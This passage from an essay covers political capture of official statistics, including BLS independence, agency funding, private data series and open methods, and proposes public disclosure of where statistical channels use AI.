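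Officials can also hide something by no longer publishing data about it. Marc Rosenblum, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's statistics office, told Malleck in *The Statistician in Charge of Immigration Data Under Trump Quit This Summer* that the department had greatly reduced its public reporting. His office still wrote internal reports for the department and the White House, so officials there could see much more of what was happening than the public could. John Sabelhaus, a former Federal Reserve official, told Straight Arrow News that he worries about inconvenient data disappearing in the same way, although he knew of no plans to eliminate the main sources.

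Governments can also change the rules that statisticians work under. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding small random errors to published data to protect people's privacy. The agencies may still merge categories or withhold figures. Pierson and colleagues report concern that this could have far-reaching effects on statistics for small areas, which researchers often need to see who is losing ground. The administration wants to move the Bureau of Labor Statistics to the Commerce Department too.

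The objection about capture applies to the other channels too. A newspaper's owner can close it, a polling firm depends on its clients, and an organization can refuse to admit an ethnographer. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI-produced accounts, because the companies that make the tools may gain from the shift in power. Capture is therefore a reason to want channels with different funders rather than a reason to prefer AI, since a government that controls one channel would still have to gain control of the others.

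A false figure is harder to keep secret when dozens of people handle the data. BLS's processing is already highly automated, and its former officials regard this as a protection because changing a preset method leaves visible traces. They are probably right about small changes by an outsider, but if a few loyal employees ran the whole system, there would be fewer witnesses, so job security for the staff matters more as automation increases. Trump's June 2026 order removed job security from about 8,000 federal employees, including some statisticians at the White House budget office, but did not name BLS.

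### Protecting a channel from its funder

Legal independence is one remedy, but its recent record is discouraging. McEntarfer's fixed term didn't protect her. The American Statistical Association notes that BLS has no statute of its own protecting the integrity of its statistics. A 2018 law and a later regulation give statistical agencies some autonomy from their parent departments, but Pierson and colleagues think the Commerce Department's privacy order directly undermines that autonomy. Brookings (2026) warns that the principles guarding the agencies' political independence are deteriorating. Stronger laws would still help, mainly by giving people grounds to sue, as the humanities grantees did.

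Dividing control of the money has worked somewhat better. The administration asked for $648 million for BLS in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $708.5 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $668 million, while Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked Congress for at least $754 million. But Congress can't protect a channel if officials don't spend what it approves, as happened at the education center.

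Private funders could pay for some things that governments neglect. Foundations already support Pierson and colleagues' monitoring of the agencies, which costs far less than producing the statistics. Sabelhaus says official data have a major gap on how people use AI at work, and that Anthropic and Microsoft have told him they want the government to fill it. If an employer survey costs $15 million a year, the largest AI companies could easily pay for one, but they would then be funding the evidence about their own influence, as governments do now. They could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a common fund several years in advance, with no say over the questions or publication.

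Overlapping private series have the best record of exposing a captured agency, as online prices did in Argentina. But a company such as ADP can close its data to researchers at any time, and private series often depend on official ones, as the online price index did for its basket. Economists who spoke to Straight Arrow News generally agreed that private data can't replace federal statistics. Private series are best for quick warnings, which somebody then has to investigate.

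Open methods make such comparisons possible. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in data or methods and that BLS will announce it in advance, along with the supporting research. Outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise, which makes it more useful than a general promise of integrity. But they can't detect false raw data from published methods alone, so researchers also need access to the individual records under strict privacy rules. BLS suspended much of that access in 2025. The administration also disbanded the advisory committees through which outside experts could question the methods. Restoring the access and the committees would probably cost very little compared with a survey.

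A public record of where each channel uses AI would cost even less. BLS already publishes the share of injury codes that its software assigns each year. Other agencies, newspapers and polling firms could publish a similar figure for each stage of their work, with the model's name and the date of any change. If five channels began using the same model to sort their material, readers would know to count them as fewer than five independent sources. A captured agency might lie in this record, but a false entry would give an auditor, a reporter or a former employee something specific to disprove.
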